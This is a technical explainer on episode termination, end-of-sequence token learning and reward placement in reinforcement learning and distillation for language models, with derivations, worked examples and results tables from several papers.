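# Episode termination and reward design in reinforcement learning for text generation

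## What an episode is when a language model writes text

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions with high rewards more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned from large collections of text to predict what comes next. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates its use at scale with these models to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions.

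The unit of this training is the episode, which is one attempt at a prompt or task, from the first generated token to the point after which no reward counts. In most classic applications, the environment fixes that point. For example, a game ends when the player reaches the goal, fails, or runs out of moves. When a language model writes, the ending depends largely on the model's own output. Yang and colleagues point out that episode length therefore both results from training and influences it.

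### Tokens, sampling and the policy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual size of the vocabulary at 32,000 to 128,000 items. Given some text $s$, the model computes a number $z_v$ for every item $v$ in the vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

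$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The model draws the next token at random from the resulting distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives each possible next token a probability, and training changes it by changing the model's parameters, $\theta$. A rollout is an answer sampled from the policy during training. Because every token is drawn at random, one prompt can produce many different rollouts, which can be compared during training.

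One item in the vocabulary, the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, ends the answer. It has a probability at every position, as all other tokens do, and this is the stopping probability $p$. Let $T$ be the length of an answer in tokens, counting the EOS token if there is one. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

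$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A three-token answer whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

### One decision per token

Reinforcement learning requires the task to be described as a Markov decision process, with states, actions, a transition rule, and a reward for each step. Han and Hu (2026) define this process for text generation in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state $s_t$ is the prompt together with everything generated so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. The transition is deterministic, so all the randomness in the process comes from the policy.

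The EOS token is the exception to the appending rule. It leads to an absorbing state, one that the process never leaves and in which every reward is zero. The reward for each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } a_t = \text{EOS} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the final reward for the complete answer. The absorbing state is partly a bookkeeping device. Answers differ in length, but if each of them continues in a state that pays nothing, one formula with an endless sum covers them all.

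That sum is the return, the total of the rewards from position $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Training tries to raise the average return, the sum of discounted rewards from a given position onward. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all frameworks for training language models set it to 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward scores the whole response, so there are no early and late rewards to balance against each other. A value below 1 makes the same reward worth less in a longer answer, which penalizes length. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single final reward, the return is the same from every position. For example, a correct five-token answer has the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, which add up to 1 from any token onward.

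### The whole answer as one action

There is a simpler description. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, calls its set-up a "bandit environment", after the slot machine: it presents a prompt, receives one response, pays a reward and ends the episode. Here the only state is the prompt, the only action is the complete answer, and the episode lasts one step however long the answer is. The quantity to maximise is the average reward over prompts and answers,

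$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

Under the usual settings, the two descriptions have the same objective. For any finished answer $y$, the rewards in the token-level process are zeros followed by one $R(x,y)$, so with $\gamma = 1$ they sum to $R(x,y)$; *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes this as the sum collapsing to a single term. The probability of generating $y$ is the product of its token probabilities, which is $\pi(y \mid x)$. Both descriptions therefore average the same rewards, weighted by the same probabilities.

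The equality still holds when the reward includes a KL penalty, a common addition that penalizes the policy for moving its token probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model. Trainers usually apply the penalty to each token, with a coefficient $\beta$. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the token penalties $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ add up to the penalty on the whole answer. The equality would fail if the discount factor were below 1 or if an answer never ended. Han and Hu have to assume that generation ends with probability one, and they note that a maximum length enforces this in practice.

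Even if both descriptions have the same objective, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating the whole answer as a single action, because only complete generations receive a reward in training on human preferences and modelling partial ones is therefore unnecessary. In its experiments, a simpler method that treated answers this way preserved performance. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that all the merit of an answer arrives with its last token, since a reader often grasps the point after four fifths of the words. It nevertheless proves that a single score is enough for an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, provided that the score equals the (discounted) sum of the tokens' true rewards. The estimate is noisy because one number has to stand for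 hundreds or thousands of separate choices.

The token-level description is clearly better for studying how episodes end. It treats an answer as a series of actions that ends when the policy samples the EOS token, and training can raise or lower the probability of that token at each position. If the whole answer is treated as one action, its ending is described only by its length. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) note in *From r to Q* that standard practice mixes the two descriptions, with a reward that treats the answer as a single choice and optimisation that runs token by token.

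### From the return to an update

To raise the average reward, the algorithm needs to know in which direction to move the parameters. The policy gradient gives that direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that would make one sampled token more likely. The final reward multiplies every term, including the one for the EOS token. In practice, the algorithm samples a batch of rollouts, averages the expression over them and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction.

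In most training, the final reward $R$ comes from either a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to score a finished answer. A verifier is a program that checks an answer, for instance by comparing it with a known result or by running tests.

Raw rewards make for a noisy update. If every answer to a prompt scores between 8 and 9, the formula pushes all of them up, and only the small differences in the push carry information. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, some estimate of the reward to expect. This leaves the average direction unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer in question: the probabilities of all answers always sum to one, so the terms that $b$ multiplies cancel out on average. The refined form of the idea is the advantage,

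$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the expected return from the text so far and $Q(s_t, a_t)$ the expected return once the token $a_t$ has joined it. It measures how much better a token did than expected, and its sign decides whether the token's probability goes up or down.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) estimates advantages with a second network, the critic, which learns to predict $V$ for partial answers. At each position it computes $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, an estimate of how much one token changed the expected return. It then adds up these differences from $t$ onwards, weighting the one $i$ tokens later by $(\lambda\gamma)^i$, where $\lambda$ is an adjustable setting. With $\lambda = \gamma = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $A_t = R - V(s_t)$. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes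 the incentive to change that probability much in a single update.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without a critic. It samples $K$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, state its advantage for answer $k$ as

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

and every token of the answer receives this one value.

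In theory, PPO can give each token in an answer its own advantage, while GRPO gives every token the same one, but the difference may be smaller in practice. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) took about 5,000 partial solutions to mathematics problems and had a small model (1.5 billion parameters) complete each one 20 times to estimate its true value. On problems it had not seen, a PPO critic missed these values by 0.161 on average, compared with 0.164 for the plain group average. After training on the same data, the critic's error fell only to 0.152, and its predictions had largely collapsed to the group average. The test covers only one small model with a frozen policy, so it doesn't rule out critics altogether, but it gives some reason to treat the answer-wide advantage as a fair first approximation for both algorithms.

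### How an episode ends

An episode of text generation can end in three ways. The policy may produce a stop token, normally EOS. The answer may reach the length limit, the largest number of tokens the trainers allow in one episode. Or a completion rule may end the episode once the task is finished, for example through a program that halts the attempt when the model's code passes all its tests.

Termination happens when the task itself ends, after which the model can earn no more reward. Truncation happens when something outside the task, such as a token limit, stops the model while it is still writing.

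Papers do not always distinguish text that ends with an EOS token from text cut off at the maximum length. Chen and colleagues treat a state as terminal in either case, and the reward function scores the result. The process that Han and Hu define gives a reward only for the EOS action, so an answer that hits the limit would, read literally, receive no reward. The two definitions give different training signals for the same cut-off text, and trainers have several other ways to handle it. The meaning of "episode" also varies. Liu and colleagues report "ten training episodes" with 128 rollouts in a batch, where the word evidently measures the length of the training run.

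A reward that arrives after an episode ends is not included in the return. Suppose a model gives a short, confident and wrong answer, and the user comes back an hour later to complain. If the episode ended with the answer, the complaint has no effect on the update, unless a reward model has learned to give lower scores to answers of that kind. Each new prompt also starts a new episode. The InstructGPT environment draws its prompts at random, so an answer does not influence which prompt comes next and is not rewarded for making a later answer easier. Only the changed parameters carry over between episodes. Trainers who want later events to count have to extend the episode to cover a whole conversation or a task with many tool calls.

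### Three answers to one sum

Take the prompt "What is 27 + 48?", a length limit of 12 tokens, and a verifier that pays 1 for a final answer of 75 and 0 for anything else. The policy produces three rollouts. One writes "27 + 48 = 75" and stops. Another writes "27 + 48 = 65", having forgotten to carry the one, and stops. The last begins to add the units and the tens separately, which is a sound method, and reaches the limit before it states a total. Counting each number and each sign as a token, with EOS at the end of the finished answers, gives these values:

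| Answer | Ending | $T$ | $R$ | $R$ − mean | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | termination (EOS) | 6 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Wrong | termination (EOS) | 6 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.71 |
| Cut off | truncation (limit) | 12 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.71 |

The mean reward is 1/3, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/9} \approx 0.47$ if we divide the squared deviations by three. Some software divides by two instead, which gives advantages of 1.15 and −0.58 but doesn't change their signs. GRPO raises the probability of all six tokens in the correct answer, including the EOS token after "75". It lowers the probability of all six tokens in the wrong answer, even though "27 + 48 =" is not a mistake and also begins the correct answer. It also lowers the probability of all twelve tokens in the cut-off answer, just as it would if the method were faulty.

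If the limit had been 20 tokens and the last answer had reached 75, the rewards would be 1, 0 and 1, and the advantages 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. Training would then encourage the careful method instead of discouraging it. The longer limit would also halve the credit for the short correct answer and double the penalty on the wrong one, even though the text of both answers would be unchanged.

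## The end-of-sequence token as an action the model learns

Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it to reproduce written example answers token by token. Every example ends with an EOS token. Training raises the probability of EOS at that last position and lowers it at every earlier position by raising the probability of another token. The model therefore begins reinforcement learning with a stopping probability that is already low in the middle of a sentence and high after a finished answer. However, the examples contain nothing after their EOS token, so the model gets no practice at ending an answer that has run past its natural end.

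Chat models often have several stop tokens. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, needs a token for the end of a document, while a chat model also needs one for the end of its turn in a conversation. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, list the stop tokens that common model families declare. The Qwen3 base models declare an end-of-text token, and the chat versions add an end-of-turn token. Llama 3.2 follows the same pattern, with separate tokens for the end of a message and the end of a turn. In Gemma 3 both versions declare the same two tokens, but the base model puts most of its stopping probability on one of them and the chat model on the other. If $E$ is the set of tokens that stop generation, the stopping probability at position $t$ is the sum

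$$p_t = \sum_{e \in E} \pi(e \mid s_t)$$

The declared set only tells the generation software where to halt. Which of the tokens the model actually produces depends on its training.

### Stopping probability and length

If the model emits the end-of-sequence token with the same probability $p$ at every position, an answer has length $T$ with probability $(1-p)^{T-1}p$, and the mean length is $1/p$. Raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.0011 therefore shortens the average answer from 1,000 tokens to about 909. Individual lengths vary widely. At $p = 0.001$, half of all answers end within 693 tokens and about 5% run past 3,000.

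Real stopping probabilities are close to zero at almost all positions and high at a few, such as the end of a paragraph that states the result. Length depends on how often the model passes one of these few positions without stopping. For example, suppose a model has given its result and could stop there or after any later restatement of 50 tokens. On average, it adds about 12 unnecessary tokens if its stopping probability at each of these points is 0.8, and 99 restatements, or nearly 5,000 tokens, if the probability is 0.01.

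The question of whether generation must end predates the present use of reinforcement learning. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that if the stopping probability never falls below some positive constant $\xi$, the chance that the model is still generating after $t$ tokens is at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Networks usually meet this condition because their internal values are bounded.

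The guarantee covers sampling from the full distribution, which many systems don't do. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling draws from the $k$ most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Beam search keeps only the few highest-scoring partial texts. All of these can leave out EOS at every step. For example, if EOS always has a probability of 0.001 but ranks 51st, full sampling gives answers of 1,000 tokens on average, while top-k sampling with $k = 50$ never stops. Welleck and colleagues proved this by constructing a network in which EOS always ranks last, and their experiments on Wikipedia text suggested that trained models have the problem too.

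They proposed two remedies. One keeps EOS among the candidates at every step, whatever its rank. The other changes the network so that the probability of EOS can only rise from one position to the next and eventually exceeds that of every other token. A steady rise fits real text poorly, because a sentence can come close to ending and then start a new thought. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) therefore lets the probability rise and fall, while still forcing it towards 1 in the long run. In current practice a length limit stops runaway answers, but sampling filters still matter for training because if a filter removes EOS from the candidates, EOS never appears in a rollout and no reward can reinforce it.

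### How a reward changes the stopping probability

The softmax formula shows how one sampled token affects the model's number for EOS, $z_{\text{EOS}}$, known as the EOS logit. At temperature 1, with a single stop token,

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\partial z_{\text{EOS}}} = \begin{cases} 1 - p & \text{if } y_t = \text{EOS} \\ -p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy gradient multiplies each of these terms by the advantage. A sampled EOS token therefore contributes $A(1-p)$ to the update of the EOS logit, and any other sampled token contributes $-Ap$, because making another token more likely makes EOS less likely.

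Now take the toy case again, in which one logit sets the same $p$ at all positions. An answer of length $T$ contains $T-1$ ordinary tokens and one EOS token, and GRPO gives them all the same advantage. Its total contribution is

$$A(1-p) - (T-1)Ap = A(1 - pT)$$

Since the mean length is $1/p$, the bracket is positive for answers shorter than average and negative for longer ones. With $p = 0.001$ the contributions are as follows:

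| $T$ | $1 - pT$ | Contribution if $A = +1$ | Contribution if $A = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Training on a short success or a long failure raises the probability of stopping, while training on a short failure or a long success lowers it. The long failure raises it even though the update makes that answer's EOS token less likely, because the update also discourages the answer's 1,999 decisions to continue, and the EOS token is its only decision to stop.

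Averaged over many rollouts, the contribution equals $-p\,\text{Cov}(A, T)$, where the covariance measures whether advantage and length rise together. If better answers tend to be shorter, the stopping probability rises and answers get shorter. If reward and length are unrelated, the contributions cancel on average, however many answers fail. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula with $A = 1$ for every example, and in the toy case the updates average to zero when $p$ is one divided by the mean example length.

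An answer that reaches the length limit has no EOS token, so its contribution is $-ApT$. For the three earlier answers to "27 + 48", with advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71 and $p = 0.1$, the correct six-token answer contributes +0.57, the wrong six-token answer −0.28, and the cut-off twelve-token answer +0.85. Most of the upward pressure on stopping therefore comes from the cut-off answer, even without the separate penalty that some trainers add for a missing EOS token.

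Unlike the toy model, a real network computes a new EOS logit from the text at each position, and a change to its parameters affects some positions more than others. PPO's clipping can also limit some contributions, and dividing each answer's loss by its length turns the expression into $A(1/T - p)$. Without that division, if the EOS probability varies by position, $pT$ becomes the sum of all the $p_t$ along the answer. Positions in the middle of a sentence then contribute very little, and the update acts almost entirely on positions where the model might plausibly have stopped.

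At one such place the calculation needs no assumption about other positions. Let $A_{\text{stop}}$ be the average advantage of rollouts that stop there and $A_{\text{go}}$ that of rollouts that continue. Stopping happens with probability $p$ and contributes $A_{\text{stop}}(1-p)$, while continuing happens with probability $1-p$ and contributes $-A_{\text{go}}\,p$. The average update to the EOS logit at that point is therefore

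$$p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{stop}} - A_{\text{go}})$$

Stopping becomes more likely if it led to better results than continuing did, even when both advantages are negative. A very small stopping probability recovers slowly because of the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.0001 at $p = 0.0001$.

### The stop token of a wrong answer

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, prove a theorem about the stop token alone. When a sampled answer ends in a stop token during GRPO training, lowering that token's probability reduces the loss (the quantity the optimiser minimises) if the advantage is negative, and raising it reduces the loss if the advantage is positive.

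With all earlier tokens held fixed, the proof concerns only the last term of the loss, which is $-A/T$ times the ratio of the stop token's new probability to its old one. Lowering this ratio reduces the loss when the advantage $A$ is negative, and raising it reduces the loss when $A$ is positive. Because of clipping, moving the ratio below $1-\epsilon$ in the first case or above $1+\epsilon$ in the second doesn't reduce the loss further, where $\epsilon$ is a small hyperparameter. The proof also assumes that the old stopping probability was neither very small nor very large.

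Fatemi and colleagues conclude that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer answers. This agrees with the term $A(1-p)$ at the position where the answer ended, but it is too strong for the answer as a whole because the theorem leaves out the $-Ap$ terms of the other tokens. In the toy case, the EOS token of a failed 2,000-token answer contributes −0.999, and the other 1,999 tokens together contribute +1.999. In a real network, the second figure would depend on how many earlier positions in the answer were good places to stop.

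The effect on stopping also depends on the other answers in the group. If $m$ of $K$ answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of $\sqrt{(K-m)/m}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{m/(K-m)}$. With one correct answer in eight, these are 2.65 and −0.38. If all eight answers end with the same stopping probability and the network's internal state is alike at every ending, the seven small pushes against stopping cancel the one large push in favour of it. For wrong answers to grow longer while right ones do not, the stopping probability must depend on something in the text that distinguishes them, such as a result that fails a check.

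The same paper's experiments fit the covariance explanation better than they fit the theorem alone. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. Part of that gap must come from hard problems, which produce both long answers and errors. That part doesn't bear on GRPO, which compares answers to the same problem. But training also linked shorter answers with higher accuracy. Fatemi and colleagues trained the model on three sets of four competition problems, which it initially solved in 37.5%, 25% and 16% of attempts. With both PPO and GRPO, answers became shorter as accuracy rose, even though most of the early attempts had failed.

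When every answer in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the theorem no longer applies. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four problems that it never solved, and its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Only the KL penalty was still active, and they suspect that short answers incurred a smaller penalty.

### When teacher and student use different stop tokens

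A policy can also lose the ability to stop for a reason that has nothing to do with the quality of its answers. Yang and colleagues found this in on-policy distillation, a method in which a student model writes the rollouts and a stronger teacher model scores each token. The update has the same form as in reinforcement learning, but every token has its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

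Training makes a token less likely if the student gave it a higher probability than the teacher did. In the main experiment, the student was a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters and the teacher was a Qwen3 chat model with 4 billion. The student trained on mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 64 rollouts per step and a limit of 7,168 tokens. Its answers grew longer until many hit the limit. It often reached the correct result early and then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

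This happened because the student ended its answers with the end-of-text token, while the teacher usually used the end-of-turn token. Suppose that after a finished answer, the student gives end-of-text a probability of 0.8, while the teacher gives it 0.001 and gives end-of-turn 0.95. Both models are likely to stop, yet if the student samples end-of-text, that token receives an advantage of $\ln(0.001/0.8)$, or about −6.7. In the actual run, the student's probability for its own stop token fell from roughly 0.8 to nearly zero.

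The student could not switch to the teacher's end-of-turn token because it almost never sampled that token. Near the end of an answer, the student gave it a probability of about $10^{-11}$. With one such opportunity in each of the run's 12,800 rollouts, the token would be expected to appear once in about eight million runs. Scoring the whole vocabulary at each position would not necessarily help, since Yang and colleagues point out that the student's own tiny probability still weights the gradient of this loss.

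They compared four fixes on this pair of models:

| Fix | What changes | Effect on answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stopping set | Generation halts on either token, but the loss stays the same | Almost none |
| Teacher mapping | The teacher's probability for all stop tokens moves to the student's own stop token | Length stays much closer to the teacher's |
| Single stop action | The loss compares the two models' total probability of stopping | Length stays much closer to the teacher's |
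| One permitted stop token | Teacher mapping, and the student can no longer sample any other stop token | Length stays much closer to the teacher's |

A shared stopping set does not fix the problem, because it changes neither the penalty on the student's own stop token nor the chance of sampling the other stop token. The remaining fixes all remove the false disagreement from the loss. With the numbers above, comparing total stopping probabilities changes the advantage from −6.7 to $\ln(0.951/0.8)$, or about +0.17, so training now reinforces the decision to stop.

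Yang and colleagues recommend teacher mapping when the mismatch is known, because it is the simplest option, and the single stop action in general, because it doesn't require choosing a preferred token. The single stop action also shortened answers substantially in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, although Llama's answers remained much longer than the teacher's. Gemma's student recovered reliable stopping while still using its own token. Checking the configuration files would not have revealed Gemma's problem, because its two versions declare identical stop tokens.

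Correcting the stop tokens affects answer length more than measured accuracy. In several models it changed scores only modestly, and gains from distillation could persist even when answers ran on. Some of the apparent damage from run-on answers depends on the scoring program. One of the two programs used reads only the last 300 characters of an answer, so it can miss a correct result followed by thousands of repeated tokens.

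A further experiment used K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. Students from the later stages already assigned the teacher's stop token a substantial probability, and their answers did not become excessively long even without a fix. A student from the end of pretraining assigned it a small but usable probability and learned to use it. Later in the run, however, its stopping probability collapsed and nearly all of its answers reached the length limit. The single stop action made this second collapse more gradual but did not prevent it, and Yang and colleagues leave its cause open.

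They do offer a partial explanation for a milder effect, the temporary growth in length that remained early in training after the fix. The teacher's score for a token covers only that token and leaves out the disagreements that will follow if the student keeps writing. Stopping avoids all of those later disagreements. Let $p$ be the student's probability of emitting EOS, and let $C$ be the expected future disagreement, measured as a KL divergence, with a value of zero after a stop. The token-by-token update then pushes the EOS logit upward by $pC$ less than an update that counts the whole future. This bias is relative, so answers can still become shorter if the teacher's immediate score favours stopping strongly enough.

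All of these experiments used single answers to mathematics problems, where every stop token means the same thing. When a model uses tools during a conversation, one token may end a message while another transfers control to a program, so treating them as one action could disrupt the exchange.

### Answers that end too early

Distillation can also produce the opposite failure. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also sees the reference solution. The two start as the same model and so share their stop tokens, but the gap between their EOS probabilities grew during training.

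To find answers that had stopped too soon, researchers gave 500 problems to a student model, a Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. It failed on 236, and the teacher model solved 210 of those. In 93 of the 210, the student's answer was shorter than the teacher's. The researchers deleted the EOS token from these 93 answers and let the teacher continue. It wrote more in 51 cases and reached the correct result in 34, which is 37% of the short answers but only 14% of all the failures. Because the teacher could see the solution, the test overstates what the student could have achieved by continuing alone.

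Their remedy adds a loss for the decision to stop. It sums the probabilities of all stop tokens, giving $p$ for the student and $q$ for the teacher, and compares the two at every position:

$$\ell = q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The loss is smallest when the student's stopping probability $p$ equals the teacher's, $q$. With a single stop token, the loss pushes the EOS logit by $q - p$. If the student would stop with probability 0.8 and the teacher with 0.1, the push is −0.7. If the student's probability is nearly zero and the teacher's is 0.9, the push is close to +0.9. The student can therefore recover from a very small stopping probability, which is hard when the update depends on the student sampling the token.

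A separate loss deals with answers that get stuck in loops. It takes passages that the model had repeated at least three times in earlier failed attempts, and lowers the probability of producing them again in the same context. The results for the smallest model show what each part does:

| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy | Answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original distillation | 22.99% | 7.55% |
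| With the stop/continue loss | 26.34% | 6.46% |
| With the repetition loss | 23.66% | 2.92% |
| With both | 27.82% | 4.77% |

The stop/continue loss produced most of the gain in accuracy, and the repetition loss produced most of the reduction in cut-off answers. With both losses, short wrong answers to problems that the teacher could solve fell from 46 to 11 out of 360 on one competition. The mean length across all the tests barely changed, from 5,219 tokens to 5,198, because some answers became longer and others shorter, so the change in stopping was not visible in the average.

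The improvement over the original method shrank as models got larger, from 4.8 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 3.7 at 4 billion and 1.3 at 8 billion. The three benchmarks contain only 100 problems in total, so the smallest gain is weak evidence. The new losses also narrowed, but did not close, the gap between the student's and teacher's EOS probabilities.

### Weaker stopping after preference training

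Training on human preferences can also lower the stopping probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to a model that conducts therapeutic conversations in Chinese with autistic children, aiming to stop it from agreeing with a child's mistakes.

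After DPO, the models assigned a substantially lower probability to EOS at the end of a good reference reply than after supervised fine-tuning alone. The probability stayed lower throughout when the models were allowed to write up to 16 more tokens. In line with this, the average length of the models' own replies rose from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and the share with at least 30 tokens rose from 2.2% to 10.4%. The rate of repeated four-token sequences also rose, from 1.0% to 4.1%.

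Their explanation is that the two answers in a pair share most of their text, and DPO changes the probability of shared tokens as well as differing ones. EOS is normally a shared token, so lowering the probability of a rejected answer also lowers the probability of its EOS, much as a negative advantage does in GRPO. Lai and colleagues therefore doubled the weight of the differing tokens in the rejected answer and halved the weight of the shared ones. This brought the EOS probability back close to its level after fine-tuning, and replies averaged 7.8 tokens.

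DPO could also have learned a preference for length from the training pairs, along with the intended preference, since preferred replies averaged 16.3 characters and rejected ones 12.8. This cannot fully explain its weaker stopping, because the reweighted method used the same pairs and produced short replies. SimPO, a related method that adjusts for length, also kept replies short, at 7.9 tokens. The weaker stopping therefore seems to depend on how a method weights the tokens and lengths of an answer, though the evidence so far comes from very short replies in one narrow field.

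## When the reward is paid and what counts as a finished answer

The training code must turn the sampled tokens into a number before a reward can change the stopping probability. For each answer, the code samples the tokens, finds where the answer ends, discards whatever follows, scores the remaining text and assigns the score to its last token. These steps define a finished answer, and the policy learns to meet that definition even where it differs from what the developers intended.

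### A full stop instead of a stop token

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of ending answers without a stop token. The researchers trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The policy wrote 24 tokens, and a reward model scored the result. Text cut at exactly 24 tokens often breaks off mid-sentence, which makes it awkward for people to judge, so the researchers required a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 and cut the text there. A continuation without one received a fixed reward of −1. For summaries, they required a line break between tokens 55 and 75 and gave the same −1 if it was missing. They call the full stop a crude approximation to the end of a sentence, and chose it because it was easy to build into the training loop.

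Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reconstructs the order of operations from the original code for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The code always sampled the full 24 tokens, even if the policy produced an end-of-sequence (EOS) token earlier. It then looked for the first full stop at or after position 16, replaced everything after it with padding, and ran the reward model on the result. Finally, it overwrote the score with −1 if there was no full stop in that range. A continuation with full stops at positions 9 and 20 therefore ended at 20, while one with full stops at 9 and 14 received −1 regardless of its quality.

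The reward model does not receive the discarded tokens, so they cannot affect the score. If they stay in the loss, they still get the same advantage as the text before them, which adds noise to the update.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI's next summarisation project, in 2020, handled this step. According to Hugging Face, the project's code stops sampling at EOS. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, who rebuilt the project in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), suspect that it always sampled 48 tokens and cut the text at EOS afterwards. Either way, the reward model scores the same text, and sampling past EOS only wastes computation.

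### Reading the score at EOS

A reward model of this kind is a language model with an extra output that produces a number at every token. Its training uses only one of these numbers per answer. People compare two summaries of the same post, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the code reads both scores $r$ at the EOS token. Nothing in the loss depends on the numbers at earlier tokens, so the network is under no pressure to make them meaningful.

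Huang and colleagues print the numbers for a summary of a Reddit post about a relationship, written by a policy with one billion parameters. These are some of them:

| Token | with | GF | … | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −5.85 | −4.99 | … | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

This summary's score is 0.65. If a length limit had cut it off after "alone", the last available number would have been −1.83, or −3.93 one token earlier. These numbers don't measure how good a partial summary is, because in all the examples Huang and colleagues examined, the outputs before EOS were almost always negative, whatever the quality of the text.

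*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the code puts the score on the last token as the final reward $R$, alongside any KL penalty, and how PPO then carries it back to earlier tokens. If the code placed the score one token too early, the return from the EOS position onwards would be zero, and the decision to stop would get no credit for the reward. The score also has less direct effect on tokens further from the end. Huang and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.95$, so a difference between the score and the critic's last prediction reaches a token 50 positions earlier with a weight of $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08. GRPO avoids both problems because it gives the whole answer a single advantage.

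### The EOS trick and the missing-EOS penalty

If a summary reaches the length limit without an EOS token, the code has no valid score to read. Huang and colleagues handle this with what they call the "EOS trick". They sample 53 tokens, which matches the longest reference summary under their tokenizer, cut the text at the first EOS, and set the final reward to

$$R = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if the answer contains EOS} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

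They suspect OpenAI's 2020 project did the same, because its released model always ended its summaries with EOS within 48 tokens. The trick gives every rollout a defined reward and discourages summaries that are too long to finish.

Reinforcement learning can only teach a policy to end its answers with EOS if the policy already samples EOS sometimes. Huang and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of using EOS as the padding token in supervised fine-tuning. The training code masks padding, so it masks the real EOS tokens too. The model then never learns to end a summary and often keeps writing. With a separate padding token, their final models learned to finish with EOS.

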